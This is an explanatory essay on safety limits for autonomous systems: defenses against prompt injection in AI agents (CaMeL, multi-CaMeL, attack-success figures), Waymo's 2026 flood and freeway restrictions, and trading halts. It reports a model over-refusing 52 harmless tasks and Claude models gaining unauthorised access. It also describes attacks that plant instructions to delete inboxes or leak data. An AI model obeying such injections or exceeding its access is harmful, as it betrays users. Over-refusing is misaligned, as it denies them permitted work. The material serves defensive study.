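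Existing limits may stop working when an agent is added to a system. Since 1995, browsers have enforced the same-origin policy, which prevents one website from reading another's data, but an agent acting for the user can read data from both. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) reports that researchers at the University of Washington tested seven browsers with built-in agents. In four of them, instructions injected into one page could make the agent fetch data from another site.

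Users who must confirm every step of an agent's work tend to start approving everything, and Willison notes that this can happen even to security experts. Some sandboxes instead group an agent's actions so that the user can undo them together. This works for edited files but not for an email that a stranger has already read.

### What current agents enforce

Anthropic has published attack success rates for several of its agents. According to the news site The Decoder, Anthropic's Auto Mode, which is available in products such as Claude Cowork, has two layers. One scans incoming data for hidden instructions before the model reads it, and the other blocks dangerous actions before they take effect. Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic has made Auto Mode the default in Claude Code, its coding agent, and relies heavily on it. The second layer is outside the main model, but if it uses another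 learned model to decide which actions are dangerous, it works as a run-time monitor and can make its own errors.

No attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios with Auto Mode on. By the 3/*n* rule, this result is compatible with a success rate of up to 2.3 per cent, even if the scenarios were independent and typical of real attacks.

VentureBeat reports older figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic tested with and without safeguards in February 2026 as an agent that operates a graphical interface. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6 per cent of cases without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them. If each attempt had an independent 17.8 per cent chance of success, attackers would have succeeded in 86 per cent of cases within ten attempts. Some cases were evidently much harder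 to attack than others, so the average success rate is a poor guide to the risk in any one case.

Newer models resist attacks better. In a general test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers' success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0 per cent for Opus 5. For coding tasks, with 200 attempts per scenario, Digital Applied (2026) reports success rates of 2.09 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 0.41 per cent for Claude Fable 5, citing Anthropic's safety report. Anthropic has since released a newer model (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

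None of these rates is a guarantee. An attacker given 100 attempts had a 1 per cent success rate against an earlier version of Anthropic's browser extension, and Anthropic still called the risk meaningful and wrote that "no browser agent is immune to prompt injection". According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

### How CaMeL handles one email

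CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, does offer a guarantee. It builds on a design Willison proposed in 2023, in which one language model plans and another reads the untrusted content. Willison illustrates it with a user who asks the agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

1. A *privileged* model sees the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the latest email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder there.
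2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and labels the text as untrusted.
3. A *quarantined* model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address. The interpreter requires the answer to have the form of an email address. It labels the address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
4. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter applies a rule that the recipient must be trusted. If the address is already on the user's list, the reminder goes out. If not, the interpreter asks the user.

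Suppose the email also contains an instruction to delete the user's inbox. The program has no step that deletes anything, and the email cannot add one, because the privileged model finished writing the program before anyone opened the email.

An attacker could instead try to make the quarantined model return a false address for Bob. The program would then run as written and send the reminder to the wrong person. Willison's original design had this flaw. In CaMeL, the unknown address triggers the question in step 4, so the outcome depends on whether the user notices that the address isn't Bob's.

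### What CaMeL guarantees

Peters-Gill and colleagues call the main guarantee *control-flow integrity*. The user's instruction and other trusted information determine a plan, and the agent can take only the paths in that plan. Untrusted text may influence which path it takes but cannot create a new one, even if an attacker completely controls the quarantined model's answers. If there are also security policies, the interpreter checks every tool call against them.

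Several things remain unprotected:

- *Content.* An injection can make the quarantined model write a false summary. *From Models to Services* (2026) describes a separate method, RobustRAG, which processes each retrieved passage on its own and combines the answers, so that a limited number of corrupted passages cannot change the result.
- *Choices within the plan.* If the program says to cancel the meeting when Bob's email declines it, a forged email can cancel the meeting.
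- *The plan and the policies.* The privileged model may misunderstand the request, and a policy may permit too much.
- *Errors in the interpreter.* Suppose a program sets a variable to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if an email mentions a deadline. If the variable stays at "no", that value reveals something about the email, but the current interpreter may still label it as trusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge this flaw, which other researchers found.

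A blunter rule, which is easier to analyse, permanently removes the tools that an injection could misuse as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves that this makes the agent secure against leaks, assuming that each injection causes a single tool call and that the model follows injections on a schedule fixed in advance. The theorem does not cover harmful actions that leak nothing, such as deleting a file. If the rule removed the email tool, the agent could not send Bob's reminder after reading his address.

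### Why protecting each agent is not enough

Many systems have one agent that receives the user's request and passes parts of it to specialist agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built such a system, gave each agent its own CaMeL protection, and asked it to send a coworker a Slack message summarizing job applicants. They had planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address.

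The main agent correctly treated the database text as untrusted, but then put the summary into its written request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its privileged model read the planted instruction and added an email to its program. The researchers call this *boundary laundering*, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to another.

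They also prove that any system lacks control-flow integrity if one agent directs others, some tool returns untrusted data, and the agents can use one tool's result in a request to another. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, gives each request two channels. One carries instructions, which may not depend on any tool's output, and the other carries data that the receiving agent's privileged model never processes. The interpreter enforces this separation.

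### How many tasks the agents still complete

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured how much these defenses hindered agents on 97 harmless office, banking, chat and travel tasks, and ran 949 attacks against each model. The percentages below are for three setups: no CaMeL, CaMeL in each agent, and multi-CaMeL.

| | Tasks completed: none / CaMeL / multi-CaMeL | Successful attacks: none / CaMeL / multi-CaMeL |
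|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6 / 73.2 / 66.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1 / 53.6 / 52.6 | 1.5 / 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3 / 42.3 / 26.8 | 24.6 / 0.4 / 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4 / 38.1 / 24.7 | 36.1 / 0.5 / 0.0 |

All the attacks that got past ordinary CaMeL used boundary laundering. The researchers did not turn on any security policies, so the results measure only the effect of separating plans from data. Fable 5 refused 52 of the harmless tasks, perhaps because they looked like a security test, which partly explains its low scores. Of the other 45, it completed 91.1 per cent without CaMeL and 84.4 per cent with either version.

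With GPT-5.5, multi-CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 20.6 percentage points and prevented no attacks, because none had succeeded without it. The reason to use it with such a model would be to stop attacks that the test did not include. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that the model is immune, since adaptive attackers in a large public competition succeeded against every leading model tested.

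Stronger models' completion rates generally fall less under CaMeL, but not always. On 112 tasks about managing industrial equipment, ordinary CaMeL reduced GPT-5.5's completion rate from 87.5 to 82.1 per cent and Fable 5's from 88.4 to 67.0 per cent.

Most of the losses occurred because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can add a step when it finds a surprising result, while a CaMeL agent can only follow branches its program already contains. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) makes the same criticism of fixed plans in changing environments. Some requests, such as "do whatever the attached form asks", are impossible by design because the steps are in the untrusted text.

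Agents that operate a computer through its screen are even harder to protect. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), a privileged model wrote the whole plan without seeing the screen. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four for tasks like Bob's reminder. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete without protection, the protected system completed 28 per cent on its first attempt and 57 per cent within five attempts. The 57 per cent figure is optimistic for real use, because somebody would have to recognise which attempt succeeded, and a failed attempt may already have deleted a file.

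Foerster and colleagues also showed how an attacker can exploit the plan's branches. The agent clicked on an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice and opened the attacker's site, while still following a valid path through the plan. Two defenses, comparing the screenshot with the page's code and asking a second model, each failed to stop some versions of the attack.

### Limits outside the model and trained rules

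Developers also train models to ignore instructions in outside text. This training can protect against harms that permissions do not cover, such as a false summary, and it may lower task completion much less than CaMeL does. Injection attacks had a success rate of 36.1 per cent against GPT-4.1 and zero against GPT-5.5, which suggests that models have improved a great deal, although the two models differ in more than their resistance to injection.

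Trained resistance depends on the model interpreting each new text correctly, which an attacker tries to prevent. A spending cap of €500 a day limits what a company can lose in a day to €500, however many attacks the model resists. Developers therefore have good reason to use limits outside the model for harms that are severe, irreversible and easy to define as actions, such as large payments or deleted backups. Trained resistance is more useful where the harm depends on meaning, as with a misleading summary, which no simple rule can distinguish from a good one.

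An outside limit also has to be set up correctly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems because a misconfigured test environment was connected to the internet. Engineers can check for this fault before a test by trying to reach an outside address from inside the environment.

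## Robotaxi limits tested by floods and construction zones in 2026

Robotaxi companies also place limits outside the driving model. They can remove a road from the cars' maps, stop sending cars out when a storm is approaching, or keep the whole fleet off one type of road. Waymo did all three in 2026, and California added its own prohibition in November. Cars still got into trouble, mostly because a limit took effect too late or Waymo lifted it before solving the underlying problem.

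### A car that detected the water and drove in

On 20 April, an empty Waymo car reached an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected the water, slowed down and kept going, according to Waymo's account in the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA)'s *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The Washington Times (2026) reports that the flood, in San Antonio, swept the car away. Nobody was hurt.

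The car's sensors detected the water, and the software classified it as potentially impassable. According to the recall report, the defect was that the car would slow but not stop for such water on higher-speed roads. The detection should have triggered the fallback but did not, and nothing outside the driving software restrained the car.

The report gives no cause. One plausible explanation is that stopping on a fast road is dangerous, since the car behind may not stop. The software also has to decide early, because a car at 40 mph needs about 49 metres to stop, assuming a half-second delay and a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared. From that distance, a deep flood can look much like a shallow puddle.

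Waymo tightened its limits the same day. It used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude more conditions from what it calls the cars' approved scope of operation, which in practice narrowed their operational design domain (ODD). In TTNews' *Waymo Issues Robotaxi Recall After San Antonio Flood Incident*, the company describes the aim as limiting access to higher-speed roads where flash floods might occur. The restrictions now depended on weather and location, so a car did not have to recognise water, and a car kept off the road needed no fallback. The drawback is that some roads close to robotaxis on days when they don't flood.

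On 24 April, Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. A recall is a formal notice of a safety defect and its remedy, and cars need not visit a garage if the remedy is a change to software or maps. The new restrictions were only an interim remedy. On 11 May, NHTSA told Waymo in a letter headed *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) that it had not supplied the final remedy and had to file an amended report. It is unclear whether Waymo has since finished the final remedy.

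### Later floods in Atlanta and San Francisco

On 20 May, exactly a month after the interim restrictions took effect, the car in Atlanta drove onto a flooded road before any official alert had arrived. Its sensors did not make up for the late alert, and its fallback left it standing in the water. Waymo then paused service in five cities. A pause is a crude limit, but with one in place the company doesn't have to predict which road will flood.

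Waymo had more warning of the storm that hit San Francisco on 18 November. The company says it tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance, according to The Machine Record's incident database entry *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. It paused the rest of the service at about 11 a.m. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* confirms that Waymo suspended service because of heavy rain and local flooding.

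Some of the remaining cars had already encountered floodwater. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes water spouting from manholes and flooding two lanes. A Waymo car stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the few lanes still open. Another car stood disabled at Bayshore Boulevard and Industrial Street. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several robotaxis caused traffic jams.

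Reducing a fleet puts fewer cars at risk but does not make the remaining cars any safer. Suppose each car on the road has a 1 per cent chance of getting stuck in water it cannot cross. About ten cars will get stuck in a fleet of 1,000 and about five in a fleet of 500, and each stuck car can still block a street.

A fleet also takes longer to reach safety than a single car. A car might need five minutes to leave a flooding road, but a company that pauses its service has to finish or cut short every trip and find somewhere dry for every vehicle. If that takes 90 minutes, the company has to trigger the pause at least 90 minutes before the streets flood. A fleet may therefore be unable to pause in time for a storm that a single car could escape.

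Waymo acted earlier for the next storm. *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that the company agreed to stop service from 23 November, before the expected heavy rain and king tides (unusually high tides). This limit was based on a forecast, without relying on the cars to assess conditions. It also meant that Waymo's cars were still not handling severe storms on their own seven months after the San Antonio flood.

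### Stopped cars that block the road

The car on Oak Street detected the water and stopped short of it, as the car in San Antonio should have done. Stopping probably made anyone inside safer, but it blocked one of the few routes open to drivers behind it. A fallback that protects the vehicle can therefore create a hazard for everyone else, particularly if an ambulance or fire engine needs the lane.

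Driverless cars caused the same problem on dry roads when they stopped in traffic during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025. A camera can detect failed traffic lights, the condition that was outside the cars' normal operation. But a power cut affects every car in the area at once, and each car that stops at a junction makes it harder for the others to cross.

Engineers usually assess a fallback one vehicle at a time. A single stopped car with its hazard lights on is a nuisance that a remote assistant, a staff member who helps the car from a distance, can often resolve. Delays grow when many cars need help at once. If 20 assistants each take two minutes per car, together they clear ten cars a minute. If 300 cars need help at the same moment, the last one waits half an hour in the lane where it stopped.

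More assistants would shorten the queue, but it would be better if cars pulled over before they lost the ability to continue, or if the company withdrew them before the junctions filled up. Withdrawal works for storms, which forecasters can often predict. Power cuts come without warning, so the cars need a fallback that clears the road even when hundreds of them use it at once.

### Construction zones and the first freeway restrictions

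Waymo's cars entered freeway construction zones at least 13 times in the spring of 2026. These zones seem easier to handle than floods because crews mark them with signs and cones and plan many of them in advance, so cars can use maps as well as cameras to identify closures.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes two ways robotaxis entered construction zones. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. In the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into lanes with active construction. According to the report, the software in these seven cars failed to recognise the zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

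Even a car that detects a closed lane may enter it if its software has the wrong priorities. If the software weighs the closure against other dangers, a large enough danger elsewhere will outweigh it. A hard limit would keep the car out of the lane whatever else the software had calculated, but a car about to be hit by a lorry may be safer among the cones. A better rule might allow entry only to avoid an imminent collision and then make the car slow down at once and leave, whereas Waymo's cars could enter a zone and continue at speed.

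The main restrictions that followed were these:

| Start | Restriction | What prompted it | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Waymo restricts freeway driving | Six entries in Phoenix | Waymo changed how it identifies and responds to closures |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again | Seven entries in the Bay Area | Cars began to return on 25 June with new software |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways | Three entries near Burlingame and an attempt to pass a police traffic break | Still in force at the end of November |
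| 17 November | Waymo stops freeway driving nationwide | The California order | Still in force at the end of November |

A ban on freeways is easy to enforce because the car's map shows which roads are freeways. The car plans a route around them, so it never has to recognise a cone or stop in a fast lane. Still, every restriction in the table began after cars had entered closed lanes or, in the last case, after a regulator had acted. Waymo could use a forecast to pull cars off the streets before a storm, but it had no equivalent for a closure it did not know about, so it responded to incidents instead.

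In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles. It kept the freeway restriction in place while it developed the remedy, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). The company began installing the new software on 16 June, started returning cars to freeways on 25 June and finished the updates by 29 June. A month later, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) still described a gradual return.

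The remedy replaced a limit that needed no perception with software that relied on perception. The updated cars recognised construction zones better, gave them more priority over other hazards, and slowed down when they detected that they might be in one. The last two improvements could not help if a car failed to notice the zone. Waymo also added some protection that worked without the car's cameras, including better identification of planned zones and more ways for remote assistants to step in.

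### The failed remedy and California's prohibition

Entries into closed lanes resumed in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three cars entered freeway lanes marked as closed with cones.

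That is 11 incidents in 40 days, compared with at least 13 in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May. Incidents continued after both the remedy and the update, but it is impossible to tell from these counts alone whether the June software made each encounter with a closure safer, because that depends on how many closures the cars met.

Lifting such a restriction requires a large but attainable amount of evidence. By the 3/*n* rule, a developer needs about 3,000 independent closures without an entry to show that its cars enter fewer than one in 1,000. A fleet that stays off freeways can collect that evidence only in simulation, on test tracks or with a person at the wheel. Closures vary in layout, lighting and traffic, so 3,000 passes by the same set of cones would be much weaker evidence.

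The incidents also came in clusters. The three cars on 9 November drove into the same closure, on Route 101 near Burlingame. Robotaxis running the same software are likely to repeat an error, whereas a human driver may correctly read a row of cones that the previous driver misread. One weakness can therefore put several cars among construction workers in a single night. Because the errors are linked, three entries at one site are weaker evidence of a high failure rate across all sites than three entries at separate sites.

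A day later, a Waymo car tried to pass a traffic break on a California freeway. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that police create these breaks by zigzagging slowly across all the lanes, which holds traffic behind them while crews remove debris or clear an accident. The Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder to overtake before an officer blocked it.

The car's path was clear, so its collision avoidance had nothing to react to. The danger was further ahead, where workers might have been standing on a road they believed was clear of traffic. Hogan argues that driving is partly social and that police often improvise rules that aren't in any software. An ODD could explicitly exclude traffic breaks, but the car would still have to recognise one to obey that limit.

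California's Department of Motor Vehicles changed Waymo's permit on 11 November to prohibit freeway operations. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a department spokesman says that these operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering active construction zones, and that the latest incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrective actions. The prohibition lasts until Waymo shows that it has effectively corrected the problem. This limit is harder than Waymo's own because the company can no longer decide alone that its remedy is good enough.

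The order covers only California, as Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, but Waymo uses the same software elsewhere. On 17 November, Waymo stopped freeway driving everywhere it had offered it. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the affected areas as the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

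Two days later, the company filed two more recalls, each apparently covering its entire driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and at the end of November Waymo was still working on a final remedy, with the freeway ban as the interim one. The other concerned junctions where a person directs traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), it followed a collision in which a car had been obeying an officer until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished the software update for that recall on 6 November.

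In an earlier recall, in December 2025, Waymo updated its software because its cars would stop for a school bus but set off again while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Claims Journal reports that NHTSA is now investigating whether the update failed, because most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the update.

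### Waymo's safety record

Waymo says that its cars are involved in 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Rivers repeats this figure without explaining how it was calculated. Waymo also says that its technology outperforms "statistically comparable human benchmarks". Analysts make such comparisons by dividing the number of crashes above some level of severity by the miles driven, for both the company's cars and human drivers.

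The result depends heavily on which human drivers the robotaxis are compared with. People crash less often per mile on freeways than on city streets, so a benchmark with many freeway miles would make robotaxis that mostly drive in cities look less safe than they are. A benchmark that included old cars, drunk drivers and icy roads would make them look too safe relative to a sober person driving a new car on the same street. Analysts also have to correct for the many minor crashes that people don't report. Serious crashes are reported more consistently, but they are rare, so comparing them requires data from a great many miles.

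Other evidence supports the company. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed freeway lanes in the autumn, and the car that the San Antonio flood swept away was empty. The company can also correct dangerous behaviour faster than driver education can. On 20 April, it restricted 3,791 vehicles within a day of the incident, whereas warnings have never stopped all human drivers from entering flooded roads. Hogan, who criticises how the cars handle police, still considers them very good in normal conditions and unlikely to hit things.

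Federal investigators are examining a collision in January in which a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica. The lack of collisions in closed lanes is only weak evidence of safety. Even if the 11 autumn incidents were independent, seeing no collisions among them would be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a collision in up to 24 per cent of entries into closed lanes.

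### Why a good average and an unsafe condition can both be real

Suppose robotaxis have two serious crashes over 200 million miles and human drivers would have 40, so robotaxis have 95 per cent fewer. If one of those two crashes happened during the 20,000 miles robotaxis drove in flooded or closed lanes, their crash rate in those lanes would be 250 times the human average of one per 5 million miles.

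People would also crash more often than usual in those lanes, so we would need a human benchmark for the same conditions to tell whether people or robotaxis drive better there. But a developer can know that the lanes are dangerous without that comparison. If the robotaxis avoided them, they would have one serious crash instead of two, but the published headline figure would rise only from 95 to 97.5 per cent.

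Crash rates also leave out near misses. If a car drives fast past construction workers and hits nobody, it adds miles but no crashes, which slightly lowers the crash rate. A low overall rate benefits passengers, but it may not protect a worker standing behind the cones, whose safety depends on how the cars behave in that lane.

The same average is a reason to keep limits narrow. If a pause sends passengers back to human-driven cars, they lose whatever safety advantage the robotaxi had on an ordinary road. At the rates in the example, 10 million ordinary miles would produce about two serious crashes with human drivers and 0.05 with robotaxis. A long ban on all freeways could therefore cause more crashes than it prevents if enough passengers switched to human drivers. Barring robotaxis only from the affected stretches while crews are at work would avoid much of that loss. Waymo would need a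 complete and current list of closures to do this, and a traffic break that a police officer had just started would not be on it.

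## When limits are sufficient for safe operation

Waymo had good reason to restrict its robotaxis on roads that might flood, but a month later the limit was not enough to keep one off a flooded road in Atlanta.

A limit is *necessary* if the system would miss its safety target without it, and *sufficient* if the system meets the target with it. Unpredictable inputs give developers a reason to think a limit necessary. To show that it is also sufficient, they have to establish five things:

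1. The system is safe enough inside the limit.
2. Every relevant hazard shows up in the variables that the limit uses.
3. The system or its operator detects a crossing in time.
4. The system can reach a safe fallback from anywhere on the boundary.
5. Something enforces the limit, and the limit creates no comparable danger of its own.

If all five conditions hold, the system is safe enough while it stays inside the envelope. When it reaches the boundary, the measurements show the danger, the monitor reacts in time, and the fallback brings the system to safety.

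In *Safe AI*, Rueß and Burton (2022) require the safe envelope to be an invariant set under automatic emergency braking. Nagumo's theorem can establish this invariance if the envelope is known and the model of the car is accurate. But Rueß and Burton point out that developers of AI systems are often unsure where the envelope lies and whether a human operator could take over. In older safety engineering, developers could usually count on a responsible operator and well-defined surroundings.

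### How each condition can fail

Suppose a car's ODD is dry roads in daylight, and the car comes to a stop sign on a pole that somebody is touching. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the person is probably a pedestrian, and the car should let them cross and then drive on. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car has to wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Koopman gives this example in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* and argues that many hazards are new combinations of ordinary things. A car that mistakes the worker for a pedestrian will drive into the work zone without breaching any limit, so it is not safe enough inside its ODD.

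The variables used to set limits may also omit a hazard. Oil on a dry road can reduce the deceleration a car achieves from 7 metres per second squared to 2. At 25 metres per second, with a delay of half a second, the car then needs 169 metres to stop instead of 57. A limit on rain and temperature does not account for the oil. Koopman and Fratrik (2019) warn in *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events* that their own list of relevant factors is unlikely to be complete.

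In Atlanta, detection came too late. Developers also cannot be sure in advance how often a detector will miss an exit because, as the National Academies note, later exits may differ from those in the tests.

A limit that triggers a fallback is safe only if the system can still reach the fallback. Suppose a drone must fly home when its battery falls to 20 per cent, and uses 4 per cent per kilometre in still air. It can then return from up to 5 kilometres away. If a headwind doubles its consumption, it can return from only 2.5 kilometres, so a drone that is 4 kilometres away when it reaches the limit will not get home, although one that is 2 kilometres away will.

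Robotaxis often rely on remote assistants, who can be out of reach. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, mention a group of robotaxis that were stranded after a concert overloaded the local mobile network. Even with a good connection, an assistant may need tens of seconds to understand a complicated scene. A car at 25 metres per second travels 500 metres in 20 seconds, so remote help is a fallback only for a car that has already stopped or can safely wait.

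Some limits fail because nothing enforces them. Koopman and Widen describe a driver-assistance system involved in at least 14 crashes with emergency vehicles, which injured 15 people and killed one. They attribute the pattern to a lack of operational design domain (ODD) enforcement combined with weak checks on driver attention.

A limit can also do harm when it is enforced perfectly. On Qantas Flight 72, the software that protected the aircraft's safe envelope responded to false data and injured people. In another of Koopman and Widen's cases, a robotaxi hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped, lost track of the pedestrian and then pulled over, dragging the person underneath. Pulling over is a standard fallback, but here it was more dangerous than staying still.

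### A formula for the remaining risk

Real systems meet these conditions only in part, so developers need to know how much risk is left. A simple formula gives an estimate:

*total risk = p_in·r_in + p_out·[(1 − m)·r_fallback + m·r_out]*

Here *p_in* and *p_out* are the shares of operating hours when conditions are inside and outside the limit, and *m* is the chance that the system fails to detect an exit. The other three terms are hourly risks of a serious accident: *r_in* inside the limit, *r_fallback* when the system detects the exit and uses its fallback, and *r_out* when it continues operating outside the limit.

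Suppose conditions are outside the limit 1 per cent of the time and the system misses 5 per cent of exits. Let the hourly risk be 10⁻⁶ inside the limit, 10⁻⁴ during the fallback and 10⁻² outside the limit.

| Source of risk | Without the limit | With the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Operating inside | 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Using the fallback | 0 | 0.95 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Operating outside | 100 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
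| Total | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.9 × 10⁻⁶ |

The limit removes about 93 per cent of the risk. Missed exits make up 72 per cent of the remaining risk, although they account for only one operating hour in 2,000.

Whether the limit is necessary or sufficient depends on the target:

| Highest acceptable risk per hour | Without the limit | With the limit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | Meets target | Meets target | Sufficient but not necessary |
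| 10⁻⁵ | Misses target | Meets target | Necessary and sufficient |
| 2 × 10⁻⁶ | Misses target | Misses target | Necessary but not sufficient |

To meet the strictest target by improving detection alone, the developer would have to reduce missed exits from one in 20 to about one in 10,000. But if the fallback were ten times safer, the system could miss about one exit in 110 and still meet the target.

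Whether a limit is necessary depends on the model and the other safeguards available. Suppose a new model reduces the risk outside the limit from 10⁻² to 5 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. The total risk without the limit is then 6.0 × 10⁻⁶, so the limit is no longer necessary to meet the target of 10⁻⁵. With the old model, a safety driver who prevented 19 out of 20 accidents outside the limit would have the same effect. The limit could still be worth keeping, because it would reduce the risk further, to 2.2 × 10⁻⁶.

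The formula is optimistic, partly because it ignores false alarms, which put the system into its fallback when nothing is wrong. False alarms in 5 per cent of the hours inside the limit would add 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ and raise the total to 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, above the middle target. A developer therefore cannot simply make the monitor more sensitive unless the fallback is nearly as safe as normal operation.

The formula also assumes that the exits the system misses are no more dangerous than the rest. Missed exits may well be more dangerous, as with the medium blur in the runway experiment. If they were three times as dangerous as the average exit, the total would be 1.7 × 10⁻⁵.

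Finally, the developer has to measure these numbers. By the 3/*n* rule, it takes about 60 exits without a miss to show that the system misses fewer than 5 per cent, and about 30,000 to show that it misses fewer than one in 10,000. The developer also needs an independent way to recognise exits, because unnoticed ones aren't counted.

### Stock-market trading halts

A limit can also change the behaviour it is meant to control. Stock exchanges are a good place to look for this effect because they have few of the other problems with limits. An exchange knows its own prices almost exactly and can stop trading whenever it chooses. But traders know where the limit is and can act before the market reaches it.

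On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Some shares briefly traded for a cent. Regulators introduced pauses for individual shares and later replaced them with price bands. For most large companies, the band extends 5 per cent either side of the average price over the previous five minutes. If trading is stuck at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the exchange pauses trading in that share for five minutes.

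Regulators also revised the halts that stop the whole market. Trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent from the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13 per cent, but neither halt applies late in the day. A fall of 20 per cent closes the market until the next day. The 7 per cent halt took effect on four days in March 2020, and the index did not fall 13 per cent during trading on any of them.

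China had a much worse experience. In January 2016 it introduced rules that halted trading for 15 minutes if the market fell 5 per cent and closed it for the day if it fell 7 per cent. The market hit both thresholds on 4 January, the first trading day under the new rules, and again on 7 January, when it closed less than half an hour after opening. Regulators then suspended the rules.

The two Chinese thresholds were only 2 percentage points apart. After the first halt, anyone who wanted to sell that day had a strong reason to sell immediately, before the market closed. That could have helped cause the second fall, but investors were also worried about a weakening currency and the approaching end of a ban on share sales by large shareholders. We cannot tell from this episode alone how much the halts contributed.

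Economists call a rush to trade before a halt the magnet effect. In 1994, Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed in a theoretical model that traders who fear being locked out may bring their trades forward, which makes prices more volatile and a halt more likely. In 2003, David Cho and colleagues found some evidence of this in Taiwan, where share prices rose faster as they approached the upper daily limit. The evidence for the lower limit was weak.

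In 1998, however, Henk Berkman and Onno Steenbeek found no magnet effect in Osaka's trading of contracts on Japan's Nikkei index. Osaka had strict price limits, and the contracts also traded in Singapore, where the limits were looser. Prices near a limit are usually moving fast already, so comparing the two markets helps separate the effect of the limit from the effect of the news. The research as a whole suggests that a magnet effect is possible but depends on the design of the halt and the market.

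In AI systems, *p_out* may not be fixed. If a limit caused the system to reach the boundary twice as often, the total risk in the example would rise from 6.9 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, and the limit would no longer be sufficient to meet the target of 10⁻⁵. This can happen when people or other software respond to the limit. Drivers who know that a robotaxi will always brake may cut in front of it more often. A software agent that detects it is nearing a spending cap might rush its remaining purchases, particularly if its training rewarded finished tasks.

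Rain does not respond to a rainfall limit, so no such rush affects the weather. The effects of stopping also differ. A trading halt leaves investors holding what they already had, although some may badly need to sell, while a car that stops in a live lane creates a new physical hazard.

### The limit as one part of a safety case

Most safety engineers treat an ODD as one part of a safety case, not as enough to establish safety by itself. The 2026 UN regulation requires such a case for driverless vehicles. *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2025) notes that UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, requires one for the system's whole life cycle.

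Another standard, ISO 21448, deals with hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, for example because the requirements were incomplete or the sensors or software were inadequate. Developers search for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour until the remaining unknown ones no longer pose an unreasonable risk. The ODD defines which conditions they search.

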